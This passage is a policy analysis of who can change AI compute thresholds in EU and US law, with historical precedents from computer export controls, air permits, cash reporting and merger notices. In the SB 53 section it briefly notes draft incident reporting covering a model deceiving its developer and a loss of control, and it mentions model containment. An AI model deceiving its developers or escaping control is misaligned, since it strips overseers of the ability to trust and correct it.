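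Parliament and the Council could have changed the number themselves in June 2026, when they approved the Digital Omnibus. The package, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), was partly a response to a compliance burden "heavier than expected". It extended several concessions for small firms to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business. These concessions mainly concern high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and none of them reduces the duties for a model above the 10^25 threshold.

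The legislators left Articles 3(64), 51 and 52 and Annex XIII unchanged. They rewrote parts of Article 97, mainly to add new powers in other areas, but kept the Commission's powers over the threshold and the designation criteria on the article's list. Leaving the threshold alone was deliberate on the Commission's part, as it had said in 2025 that it preferred to keep the threshold separate from the wider simplification of EU digital law. The legislature has therefore recently confirmed the Commission's power to change the number and left the decision to it.

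Enforcement then began on schedule. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) described Brussels as the world's top AI regulator from 2 August. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. On 16 November, the AI Office also gave the Act's Advisory Forum an overview of recent developments in capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The Commission would need much the same evidence to decide on the threshold.

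The Commission has understandable reasons to wait. Bertuzzi described a tension between keeping the rules up to date and keeping them predictable for companies. Raising the threshold would exempt some developers just as the Commission is investigating incidents at the largest ones, and lowering it would go against what France and Germany asked for. Leaving it unchanged avoids both disputes, and the Commission can still deal with a dangerous model below the threshold by designating it.

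For smaller developers, though, the delay has the same effect as slowly lowering the threshold. Each year, a 10^25 run gets cheaper and the models it produces fall further behind the frontier, while the duties stay the same. When the Commission's first five-year term ends in August 2029, the chips for such a run will probably cost $6 million to $7 million, about half of today's price. The April 2025 forecast was for 165 models above the threshold by the end of 2028. Many of their developers could argue convincingly that their models are not among the most advanced, but each will have to do so separately unless the Commission raises the threshold first.

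## Who can change the thresholds in the United States?

The European Commission can lower its threshold without a new law, but no federal or Californian agency can currently do the same. California's Legislature kept the decision for itself, and New York and Illinois also wrote 10^26 into their statutes. The Commerce Department had the power for about fifteen months, until President Trump revoked the executive order that granted it. The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main federal bill, would let an official raise the threshold but not lower it.

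| Measure | Who could change the threshold | Could they widen the scope without a new law? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Commerce Department | Yes | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | A state agency, with a board's approval | Yes, but not below a minimum training cost | Vetoed |
| California SB 53, July 2025 draft | Attorney General | Only to well-resourced developers at the frontier | Amended |
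| California SB 53, final version | Legislature, after yearly recommendations | No | In force |
| Senate bill S. 2938 (2025) | Congress, after a proposal by the Energy Secretary | No | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | An Under Secretary of Commerce | No, they could only narrow it | Introduced |

### The 2023 executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023. It required companies to report to the Commerce Department on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. These thresholds were defaults, and the order told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly.

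The Secretary had to consult other departments but could raise or lower the threshold without anyone's approval. The only real limit was that the order covered only models with at least tens of billions of parameters and abilities that posed a serious risk. The Secretary could still have set the threshold far below 10^26, since training a model with 20 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes only 1.8 × 10^24 operations.

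The department never used this freedom. In September 2024 it proposed a reporting rule that kept the 10^26 threshold for models. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), before the department had finished the rule. Biden had based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Congress had no vote on the threshold, and a new president could abolish it by revoking the order.

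### SB 1047 and its minimum cost

California's SB 1047 would have given a state agency a similar power, limited by a dollar amount. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act* (2024), a reprint of the bill in a database of AI laws, lists two kinds of covered model. The first was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The second was a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

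The state's Government Operations Agency would have had to issue regulations updating both compute figures by January 2027 and every year after. A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve them. Its nine members would have included people from the AI industry and the open-source community, as well as experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. Nobody with a financial interest in a company the board regulated could have been a member.

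The agency could have lowered the compute figures, but not the dollar amounts, which would have risen each year with California's consumer price index. At about $14 million per 10^25 operations, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. If the agency had cut the main threshold to 10^25 operations this year, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 would still have been outside the law, because it would have cost about $70 million, less than the $100 million threshold.

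Like the minimum cost in New York's original act, this one would have protected more models as computing got cheaper, and indexing it to inflation would have protected still more. With 3 percent inflation, the minimum would have risen to about $116 million after five years, which by then should pay for 3 to 4.5 × 10^26 operations. The agency could not have covered models below that minimum.

The agency would have had more room to lower the threshold for fine-tuning. At today's prices, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million, so it could have lowered the threshold by regulation to about 7 × 10^24 before reaching the $10 million minimum. That would have covered companies that spend between $10 million and $42 million on fine-tuning a frontier model.

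### How SB 53 lost its delegated power

Scott Wiener's next bill, SB 53, also started with a power to change its definition of a "large developer". *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 July, describes a version that defined the term as anyone who had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. From 2027, the Attorney General could have replaced that definition by regulation and updated it every year.

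Even then, the Attorney General couldn't have used the power to regulate small companies, because the definition had to apply to "well-resourced large developers at the frontier". The Attorney General could have lowered the threshold to cover a rich company with an efficient model. But if the Attorney General decided that poorer developers, or ones well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the bill required a report to the Legislature with a proposal. Those developers would have stayed outside the definition until the Legislature passed another law.

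At the July hearing, the committee also added a minimum revenue of $100 million a year to avoid "over-burdening smaller startups". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two industry groups, opposed the bill. Others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, said they would oppose it unless the Legislature amended it.

By early September the bill was much narrower. Legislators had replaced the Attorney General's power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, raised the minimum revenue for the full duties to $500 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. In its analysis for a hearing on 11 September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed the changes to opponents' concerns. It also warned that the amended text had gone into print so late that some groups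 might not have had time to update their positions.

The effect on a small developer was less simple. These are the duties of two companies that have each trained a model above 10^26 operations:

| Version of SB 53 | Company with $60 million in yearly revenue | Company with $200 million in yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July 2025 | All duties | All duties |
| Amendments for the 16 July hearing | None | All duties |
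| Final version, September 2025 | Light duties | Light duties |

The larger company gained a great deal from the September changes. The smaller one was briefly exempt, but then had to produce a short release report and incident reports because the final version created a lower tier with no minimum revenue.

The September changes also narrowed incident reporting. The July version required large developers to report serious incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, even those trained with less than 10^26 operations. These incidents included a loss of control that damaged property, and a model deceiving its developer, even without proof that the deception had materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. The July wording would have been more likely to cover the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 than the wording Newsom signed.

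### California's yearly recommendations

The California Department of Technology doesn't seem to have published its first recommendations yet. Its entry in the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives a deadline of 1 January 2027. The entry listed no filing in August 2026.

The California Department of Technology accepted public comments until the end of May 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute. Commenters therefore couldn't have considered either event, but the department must also assess recent evidence itself.

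It could reasonably recommend raising or lowering the threshold. Under the statute, the definition of "frontier model" should cover models at the frontier of AI development. The size of the largest known training runs is a reason to raise the threshold, but there are frontier Claude models below it, which is a reason to lower it or add another test. The definition of a large developer is meant to cover "well-resourced" companies, so it would be hard to justify recommending that the full duties apply to startups.

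The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53. No comparable federal definition currently exists. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and a federal official later raised the act's threshold, the department would have a strong reason to recommend the same increase in California.

Even if the department made a recommendation promptly, a bill the Legislature passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. An urgency bill could take effect sooner, but it needs a two-thirds majority. The Legislature can also change the threshold without waiting for the department or following its advice.

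### A Senate bill that leaves the decision to Congress

In September 2025, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would require developers of systems above 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

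The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Like an ordinary law, a joint resolution needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature. The bill doesn't set a deadline for the vote or provide a faster procedure, so a proposal could wait indefinitely. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* suggests that the mechanism is meant to keep the threshold realistic as algorithms improve, but the Secretary can do little more than propose changes.

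In the EU, a change to the threshold takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Congress couldn't simply copy that arrangement, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress has to pass a law to overturn an executive decision and can't do it by a vote of one chamber.

The Senate bill would be strict about the threshold but would define developers broadly, as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system, whatever their revenue. California's law normally doesn't apply to a startup that fine-tunes an open model another company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. Under the Senate bill, that startup could have to join the testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day if it refused. The bill doesn't define a substantial modification, so the outcome would depend on how the department and the courts interpret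 the term.

### A classified capability threshold

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI, which doesn't use a compute threshold. According to the Congressional Research Service, it gave agencies until 1 August to develop a classified process for deciding whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". Officials could presumably change the benchmarks without asking Congress, and a startup might be unable to find out how close its model was to qualifying.

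The consequences are limited because the scheme is voluntary. The order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to examine a covered model before they share it with other trusted partners. But the government also has other means of control. According to the same report, the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

### The FRONTIER Act's power to raise the threshold

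The FRONTIER Act would create three tiers of developers. All of them must have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and the upper two tiers also depend on revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Release reports and incident reports |
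| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a safety framework and a yearly audit of whether the developer follows it |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also assessments by a licensed outside organisation of whether its precautions are adequate |

Because of the spending test, the FRONTIER Act's large tier would cover different companies from California's. An AI laboratory with $40 million in yearly revenue that had spent $1.2 billion on AI over three years would be large under the Act but not in California. A bank with $20 billion in yearly revenue that had spent only $400 million on AI would be large in California but have only the basic federal duties.

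Those basic duties would also be somewhat heavier than California's. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, every frontier developer's release report would have to cover risk assessments, which California requires only from large developers. The summary also describes a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, which could apparently apply to a startup that didn't publish its report. California sets no fine for small developers.

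A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system and could revise the thresholds for all three tiers. This official could raise the compute threshold and the revenue and spending minimums by regulation. Raising the compute threshold would release developers from every tier at once.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill sets out the procedure in some detail:

1. At least every two years, the Under Secretary reviews the thresholds, decides whether an increase is justified and publishes the reasons.
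2. The aim is to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that don't. The Under Secretary has to consider more efficient algorithms and chips, training costs, inflation and the effect on the companies concerned.
3. The public can comment on a proposed increase.
4. An increase takes effect no earlier than 180 days after the final version appears.

The aim would make sense for a power to both raise and lower the threshold. The Under Secretary could not use this power to lower the threshold, even if a review found that models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations had become dangerous.

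It's less clear whether the official could reverse an increase. An agency can normally repeal its own rules, and lowering the threshold from 10^27 back to 10^26 would not put it below the number in the statute. But a company that the increase had exempted could argue that the power to raise the threshold doesn't include the power to lower it.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but considers this one of its weaknesses. If better algorithms let the most advanced developer reach the same capabilities with fewer operations than its competitors, the Under Secretary might need to lower the threshold. Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models fits that scenario well. King wants Congress to at least allow changes in both directions.

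King also points out that a company could spend more than $10 billion before earning any revenue and still not count as very large. It wouldn't count as large either, because that tier also requires revenue, so it would have the same duties as a small startup. King proposes letting either revenue or spending qualify a company for the very large tier.

The Under Secretary couldn't extend the bill to more developers but could require more of those it already covers. The bill directs the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and to review them every year. These requirements could become much more demanding without another vote in Congress. The Under Secretary would also decide what counts as a substantial modification of a model, which affects how often a developer of any size has to publish a new report.

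The bill could also make it harder for states to widen their own laws. Trahan's office says it would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25, a court would probably treat the obligations of the newly covered developers as new. In that case, only Congress could extend such obligations to more developers.

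Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. It went to two House committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action in early September. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor, wanted a committee vote that month and hoped to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor. If the FRONTIER Act hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

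### What the courts would allow

The Constitution doesn't require Congress to be this cautious. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't hand its lawmaking power to an agency, but it can let an agency fill in details if the law contains an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow. The Supreme Court hasn't struck down a federal law for breaking this rule since the 1930s.

In June 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Court declined to make the doctrine stricter. The case concerned the charges that phone companies pay to subsidise service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to collect enough money for this purpose but hadn't set a maximum, and the challengers argued that the law needed a numerical or similar cap. The Court ruled six to three that the wording of the law already limited how much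 the commission could collect and what the money could pay for.

By the same reasoning, Congress could let an agency lower a compute threshold without specifying how far, provided the law made clear which risks the threshold was meant to address. The FRONTIER Act already defines catastrophic risk in detail and lists factors to consider. If Congress added the words "or decrease" to the Under Secretary's power, the amended power would probably survive a challenge, at least with the present Court. The sponsors made a political choice to allow only increases, and Trahan's office describes the rulemaking power as "narrow".

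When a law's wording is vague, judges now decide for themselves what it means. Until 2024, courts usually accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice, known as Chevron deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. If the Energy Department decided under the Senate bill that any fine-tuning was a substantial modification, a startup could ask a court to reject that interpretation, and the court wouldn't have to defer to the department.

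The ruling has less effect where Congress explicitly gives an agency discretion. Since the FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to define "substantial modification", a court would mainly check that the official had stayed within the bill's limits and given good reasons. Companies that adapt models would find a broad definition harder to challenge under the FRONTIER Act than under the Senate bill.

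Neither ruling lets an agency change a number in a statute without permission from lawmakers. An agency can't interpret 10^26 as 10^25, and in 2014 the Supreme Court refused to let environmental regulators rewrite statutory numbers for greenhouse gas permits. The rulings don't govern what state law lets state agencies do, so California's legislature could restore the Attorney General's power.

A future president could still try to impose a reporting duty under an existing law, as Biden did, and the order could set any threshold. But if a company sued, judges would now decide for themselves whether the Defense Production Act lets the government demand regular reports on AI training. Congress didn't have AI in mind when it passed that law in 1950.

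### Which way amendments moved the scope

Until July 2026, amendments mostly reduced the number of developers with expensive duties. California's SB 53 is the clearest case, and New York followed by adopting the same two tiers. The federal bill is harder to classify, because its sponsors changed nearly every minimum between their first draft in June and the version they introduced in July.

The June draft, called the Great American AI Act, was closer to the state laws. Under it, a federal official would only have made yearly recommendations on the definitions from 2028, much as in California, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The analysis also notes that, unlike the states, the draft exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less from even the basic duties. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of that draft gives the minimum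 for large developers as $500 million. For a developer whose model is above 10^26 operations, the minimums changed like this:

| Duty | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Release and incident reports | Over $50 million in revenue | No minimum |
| Safety framework | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over three years |
| Assessment by a licensed outside organisation | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, over three years |

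A company with $600 million in yearly revenue would have needed a licensed assessment under the June draft, but not under the July bill, because it earns only $1.8 billion in three years. The July bill also applied the basic duties to startups with no revenue, which the June draft had exempted from all duties. Legislators had made the same two kinds of change to SB 53 between July and September 2025, reserving the most expensive requirements for richer companies and removing the minimum revenue that would have exempted startups from the cheaper ones.

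## What happened to fixed thresholds in other fields?

Compute thresholds are new, but American governments have set other legal thresholds as fixed numbers for decades and have had to deal with the results. The closest precedent is the export controls on fast computers in the 1990s, which were also based on a count of operations. Rules on air permits, cash transactions and company mergers have worked out differently over time.

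| Fixed threshold | What changed | Who came under the rule | Who corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on computers above 2,000 million operations a second (1996) | Chips got faster | Makers of desktop computers, by 1999 | The President, after a six-month wait |
| Air permits at 100 or 250 tons of emissions a year | Greenhouse gases began to count | Potentially millions of small emitters | An agency tried, but the Supreme Court rejected its method |
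| Bank reports on cash transactions above $10,000 (1972) | Inflation | Businesses and people moving ordinary sums | Nobody, for more than 50 years |
| Merger notifications above $50 million (2000) | Inflation and economic growth | Few, because the number rises too | A formula, every year |

### Export controls on fast computers

The United States restricts sales of fast computers to some countries because the buyers could use them to design weapons or break codes. In the 1990s the Commerce Department measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. AI laws use the total number of operations in a training run instead, but both kinds of threshold are based on computing, which keeps getting cheaper.

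The early thresholds soon became outdated, as McLoughlin and Fergusson explained to Congress in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2003). In 1992 the department defined a high-performance computer as one above 195 MTOPS, and in 1994 raised the figure to 1,500. By 2001 most new desktop computers ran at 2,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, 10 to 30 times the 1992 threshold.

From January 1996, sellers needed a licence to export computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers, or above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers, in a group of 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. In 1997 Congress also required sellers to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries. If any of four government departments objected within ten days, the seller had to apply for a licence. The President could raise the notification threshold only after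 sending Congress a written justification and waiting six months.

Desktop computers passed 2,000 MTOPS in 1999. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's auditing office, lists Motorola's 400-megahertz G4 chip at 2,469 MTOPS and a 700-megahertz AMD chip at 2,130. Apple put the G4 in its Power Mac and used the export rule in its marketing. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* describes the rule as a ban, but under the controls GAO described, a civilian buyer in China could still get a Power Mac if the seller gave notice and no department objected.

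Most sellers therefore faced paperwork and a short delay. Between November 1997 and August 1999, the government approved 4,092 high-performance computers for export to the 50 countries, and only 141 (3.4 percent) needed a licence.

In July 1999, before the Power Mac G4 went on sale, President Clinton announced that the threshold would rise from 2,000 to 6,500. The six-month wait delayed the increase until early 2000, so for several months the rule covered a desktop computer that the government had already decided to exempt.

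The limit for civilian buyers in the same countries could rise immediately:

| Date | Civilian limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

After three and a half years without a change, presidents raised the export-control limit on computer speed five times in thirty months. They based the new numbers on what manufacturers expected to sell in the next few months, so in practice the limit was a relative threshold that officials updated by hand. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), the government chose 28,000 MTOPS because it expected eight-processor computers with a speed of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001.

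GAO thought the justifications were inadequate. By law, the President had to assess all significant military uses of the newly released computers and how those uses would affect national security. The August 2000 justification covered only 22 of 172 known military uses and didn't assess the security impact of any of them. The administration had raised the limit because the computers had become too common to control, but it hadn't shown that they were harmless. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) and *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) criticised later changes for similar reasons.

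Computer makers wanted faster increases. CCIA (2000), a computer and communications trade association, called the system "badly broken" and urged Congress to abolish the 180-day wait or cut it drastically. *Senate Hearing 106-596* records that exporters supported a bill to shorten the wait, though the bill also raised serious concerns. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000.

### Replacing the measure took longer

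Raising the limits could not fix the weaknesses of MTOPS as a measure. By 2000, engineers had linked ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit for a single machine. A foreign weapons laboratory could buy many small computers without a licence, even though the seller of one faster machine still needed one. Government experts and manufacturers told GAO that MTOPS was "outdated and invalid".

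McLoughlin and Fergusson report that a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments had reached much the same conclusion in 1995, but that nobody could agree on a replacement. The government adopted one in April 2006. Changing the unit took more than ten years, although a president could raise the number within months.

The Commerce Department's export office described the new formula in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The old one included low-precision operations, which cheap chips had learned to do in large numbers, and it overstated some computers' scientific ability by as much as a factor of two. The new formula counts only high-precision floating-point operations, with a weight for the type of processor:

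adjusted performance = weight × trillions of high-precision operations per second

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for other processors. The new limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second, so an ordinary machine could reach 2.5 trillion actual operations a second before its seller needed a licence, while a vector machine could reach only about 0.83 trillion.

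AI laws have a weakness similar to the old formula's, because they also count low-precision operations in full.

The bureau expected the 2006 change to cut licence applications for these computers by about 90 percent over six months. That meant only six fewer applications, because earlier increases in the threshold had already exempted most machines from licensing.

Officials also forgot about one number. Computers of 500 MTOPS or less were exempt from a rule that required notice to Congress before certain sales to countries that the US accused of supporting terrorism. Once the main limit rose above 500, no controlled computer was slow enough to qualify for the exemption. The bureau admitted in 2006 that the 500 figure had been "repeatedly overlooked". AI laws also have secondary numbers that officials could neglect, such as the 10,000 business users in the EU's designation criteria.

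The replacement needed updating too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) raised the limit from 29 to 70. The 42 countries that coordinate these controls had agreed on the increase in December 2021, expecting it to be enough for "a few years' growth", but it took effect in the United States only in March 2023. Congress's 60-day review accounted for just two of those fifteen months.

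In January 2025 the bureau issued an export rule for AI models that combined a fixed threshold with a relative one. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule covered the parameters of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones. As open models improved, more closed models would have become exempt automatically. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, so the combination was never tested in practice.

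### Air permits and greenhouse gases

The Clean Air Act requires permits to build and operate large sources of pollution. Congress set the thresholds at 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the facility and the type of permit. For a pollutant such as sulphur dioxide, those thresholds mainly cover power stations and factories. Burning fuel produces far more carbon dioxide than sulphur dioxide, so a large office building can exceed 100 tons a year from heating alone.

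The thresholds stayed the same, but greenhouse gases began to count toward them. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Air Act's general definition of an air pollutant includes greenhouse gases. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then set greenhouse gas standards for cars. Under the agency's reading of the Act, those standards meant that from 2 January 2011 a building or factory could need a permit because of its greenhouse gas emissions alone.

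In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA*, the 2014 decision that settled the matter, the justices cited the EPA's own projections of what would happen if it applied the statutory thresholds:

| | Before | With greenhouse gases |
|---|---|---|
| Applications for construction permits | About 800 a year | Nearly 82,000 a year |
| Yearly cost of administering them | $12 million | Over $1.5 billion |
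| Facilities needing operating permits | Under 15,000 | About 6.1 million |
| Yearly cost of administering them | $62 million | $21 billion |

The EPA tried to prevent this by raising the thresholds itself. Its 2010 "Tailoring Rule" applied the greenhouse gas requirements only to facilities emitting at least 75,000 or 100,000 tons a year, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Supreme Court Trims Back EPA Efforts to 'Tailor' Greenhouse Gas Permitting*. That was up to a thousand times the threshold in the Act. The same year, *EPA Finally Issues “Tailoring Rule,” Now With Even Higher Thresholds* (2010), from the law firm Troutman, asked whether an agency could change by regulation the definition of a term that Congress had already defined.

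EPA had planned to phase in the greenhouse gas requirements and consider smaller sources later. But in its *Prevention of Significant Deterioration and Title V Greenhouse Gas Tailoring Rule* (2012), the agency decided not to lower the thresholds.

In June 2014 the Supreme Court ruled against the EPA on the permits by five votes to four (Faegre Drinker, 2014). The majority thought Congress had designed these permits for a "handful of large sources capable of shouldering heavy substantive and procedural burdens" (Justia, *Util. Air Regulatory Grp. v. Envtl. Prot. Agency*, 2014). In its view, if counting greenhouse gases brought in millions of small emitters, the EPA had misread the Act, and it couldn't fix the problem by replacing the Act's clear numbers with its own.

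The Court upheld another part of the rule, as McDermott Will & Schulte's *Supreme Court Issues Divided Ruling on EPA's Tailoring Rule* (2014) explains. If a plant already needs a permit because of its other pollutants, the EPA can also require it to control its greenhouse gases. These plants produced about 83 percent of greenhouse gas emissions from stationary sources. The extra facilities the EPA had wanted to regulate produced only 3 percent, so leaving them out reduced the rule's coverage only slightly.

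The EPA lost even though it had raised the thresholds to spare small businesses. An American agency that wanted to protect startups from an outdated compute threshold would have the same problem unless the legislature had given it the power to raise the threshold, as the FRONTIER Act would. The European Commission already has that power.

A compute threshold could also cover more developers if a regulator changed what counted toward it. The EU counts compute used to generate private training data, and a regulator elsewhere might try to apply the same rule under a law that doesn't mention it. If that brought in hundreds of small developers, they could argue that the legislature had meant the law for a few large companies and that the new interpretation must be wrong. They could cite the 2014 decision in support, at least against a federal agency.

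### The $10,000 cash report

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, which is supposed to help investigators find money laundering. The Treasury set this threshold by regulation in 1972 under the Bank Secrecy Act. At the time, $10,000 was more than a typical American household earned in a year, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Why Do 1970s Prices Dictate Anti-Money Laundering Rules?*

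GAO calculated that the $10,000 threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had risen with inflation since 1972. The Treasury had still not adjusted it when GAO reviewed the system in December 2024.

GAO's *Money Laundering* (1993) reported that banks filed nearly all of the 9 million reports in 1992. More than 90 percent of the reports concerned businesses. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2008) found that the total for 2006 was over 15 million. The yearly number has risen by about 62 percent since 2002. A larger economy would have produced more reports anyway, but GAO estimated that indexing the threshold to inflation would have cut filings by at least 90 percent a year since 2014.

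Many of the reported transactions were slightly above the threshold. More than half of the 1992 reports were for $20,000 or less, and doubling the threshold would have eliminated 65 percent of the 2018 reports, according to GAO. A modest increase in the EU's compute threshold would likewise exempt many developers just above it.

Banks can exempt certain customers from the reports, but GAO thought in 2008 that banks could use these exemptions more. The EU also relies on individual exceptions when it lets companies contest the presumption of systemic risk. Such exceptions do little to narrow a rule if companies find them too much trouble to use or officials are slow to grant them.

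The Treasury could raise the $10,000 figure without a new law because it had set the figure itself. GAO found that investigators used only a small portion of the reports, and in 2024 it recommended reducing the number of unused ones. Raising the threshold was one way to do so. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, agreed with the recommendations.

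In March 2025 FinCEN lowered the threshold for some businesses, ordering cheque cashers, money transmitters and similar businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200. It raised this local threshold to $1,000 in September. Officials had left the outdated national threshold unchanged for half a century, but they could use existing powers to require reports on much smaller transactions.

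### Merger notifications

Companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait before completing it. Amendments from 2000 require the FTC to adjust the notification thresholds for changes in gross national product, a measure of the income of a country's residents, according to Paul, Weiss' *Hart-Scott-Rodino and Clayton Act Section 8 Thresholds for 2026*.

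The minimum size at which companies must report a deal started at $50 million and reached $126.4 million in 2025 and $133.9 million in 2026, according to *FTC’s 2026 Adjustments to HSR Filing Thresholds* (Prosek and Chadd, 2026). Without indexing, it would still be $50 million, little more than a third of today's minimum. The FTC published the latest figures on 16 January 2026, and they took effect on 17 February. The agency didn't have to justify the increase to Congress, and companies didn't have to lobby for it.

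GNP rises with real economic growth as well as inflation, so the threshold has risen faster than prices over time. The threshold can also fall. Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026) notes that the thresholds tend to rise every year except during recessions.

Even if the reporting threshold for mergers rises, the FTC and the Justice Department can still challenge harmful mergers below it. The EU similarly combines a compute threshold for AI models with a power to designate individual models below it.

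Copying this arrangement for AI would require a reliable index. The government publishes GNP figures, but no official statistic tracks the largest training run, and the leading companies have become more secretive about their compute.

### How far these cases apply to AI

Between 1972 and 2023, inflation reduced the real value of the cash threshold by a factor of 7.3. Computing changes much faster:

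| What changed | Yearly rate | Time for a 7.3-fold change |
|---|---|---|
| US prices, 1972 to 2023 | 4 percent | 51 years |
| Cost of a fixed amount of computation | Falls 1.3- to 1.4-fold | 6 to 8 years |
| US export limits on computers, 1992 to 2002 | Rose about 2-fold | 3 years |
| Largest training run, in Epoch AI's median scenario | Grows 4.6-fold | 16 months |

A startup could therefore afford enough compute to reach a threshold within a few years, while a bank customer might not notice the effect of inflation for decades. Compute thresholds also have to be reviewed more often. The FRONTIER Act would require a review at least every two years, but a two-year interval would have been too long for the computer export limits between 1999 and 2002.

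Raising a compute threshold is also riskier than raising the cash threshold, because new models trained with 10^26 operations should be more capable each year as algorithms improve. A $10,000 deposit is no more suspicious now than it was in 1972, so the Treasury could raise the figure without ignoring a new danger.

The computer controls are a better comparison. A 7,000-MTOPS computer was as useful for military work in 2002 as in 1996, but by 2002 such computers were too common to control. A government might eventually raise a compute threshold for the same reason, even if models below the new threshold were still dangerous.

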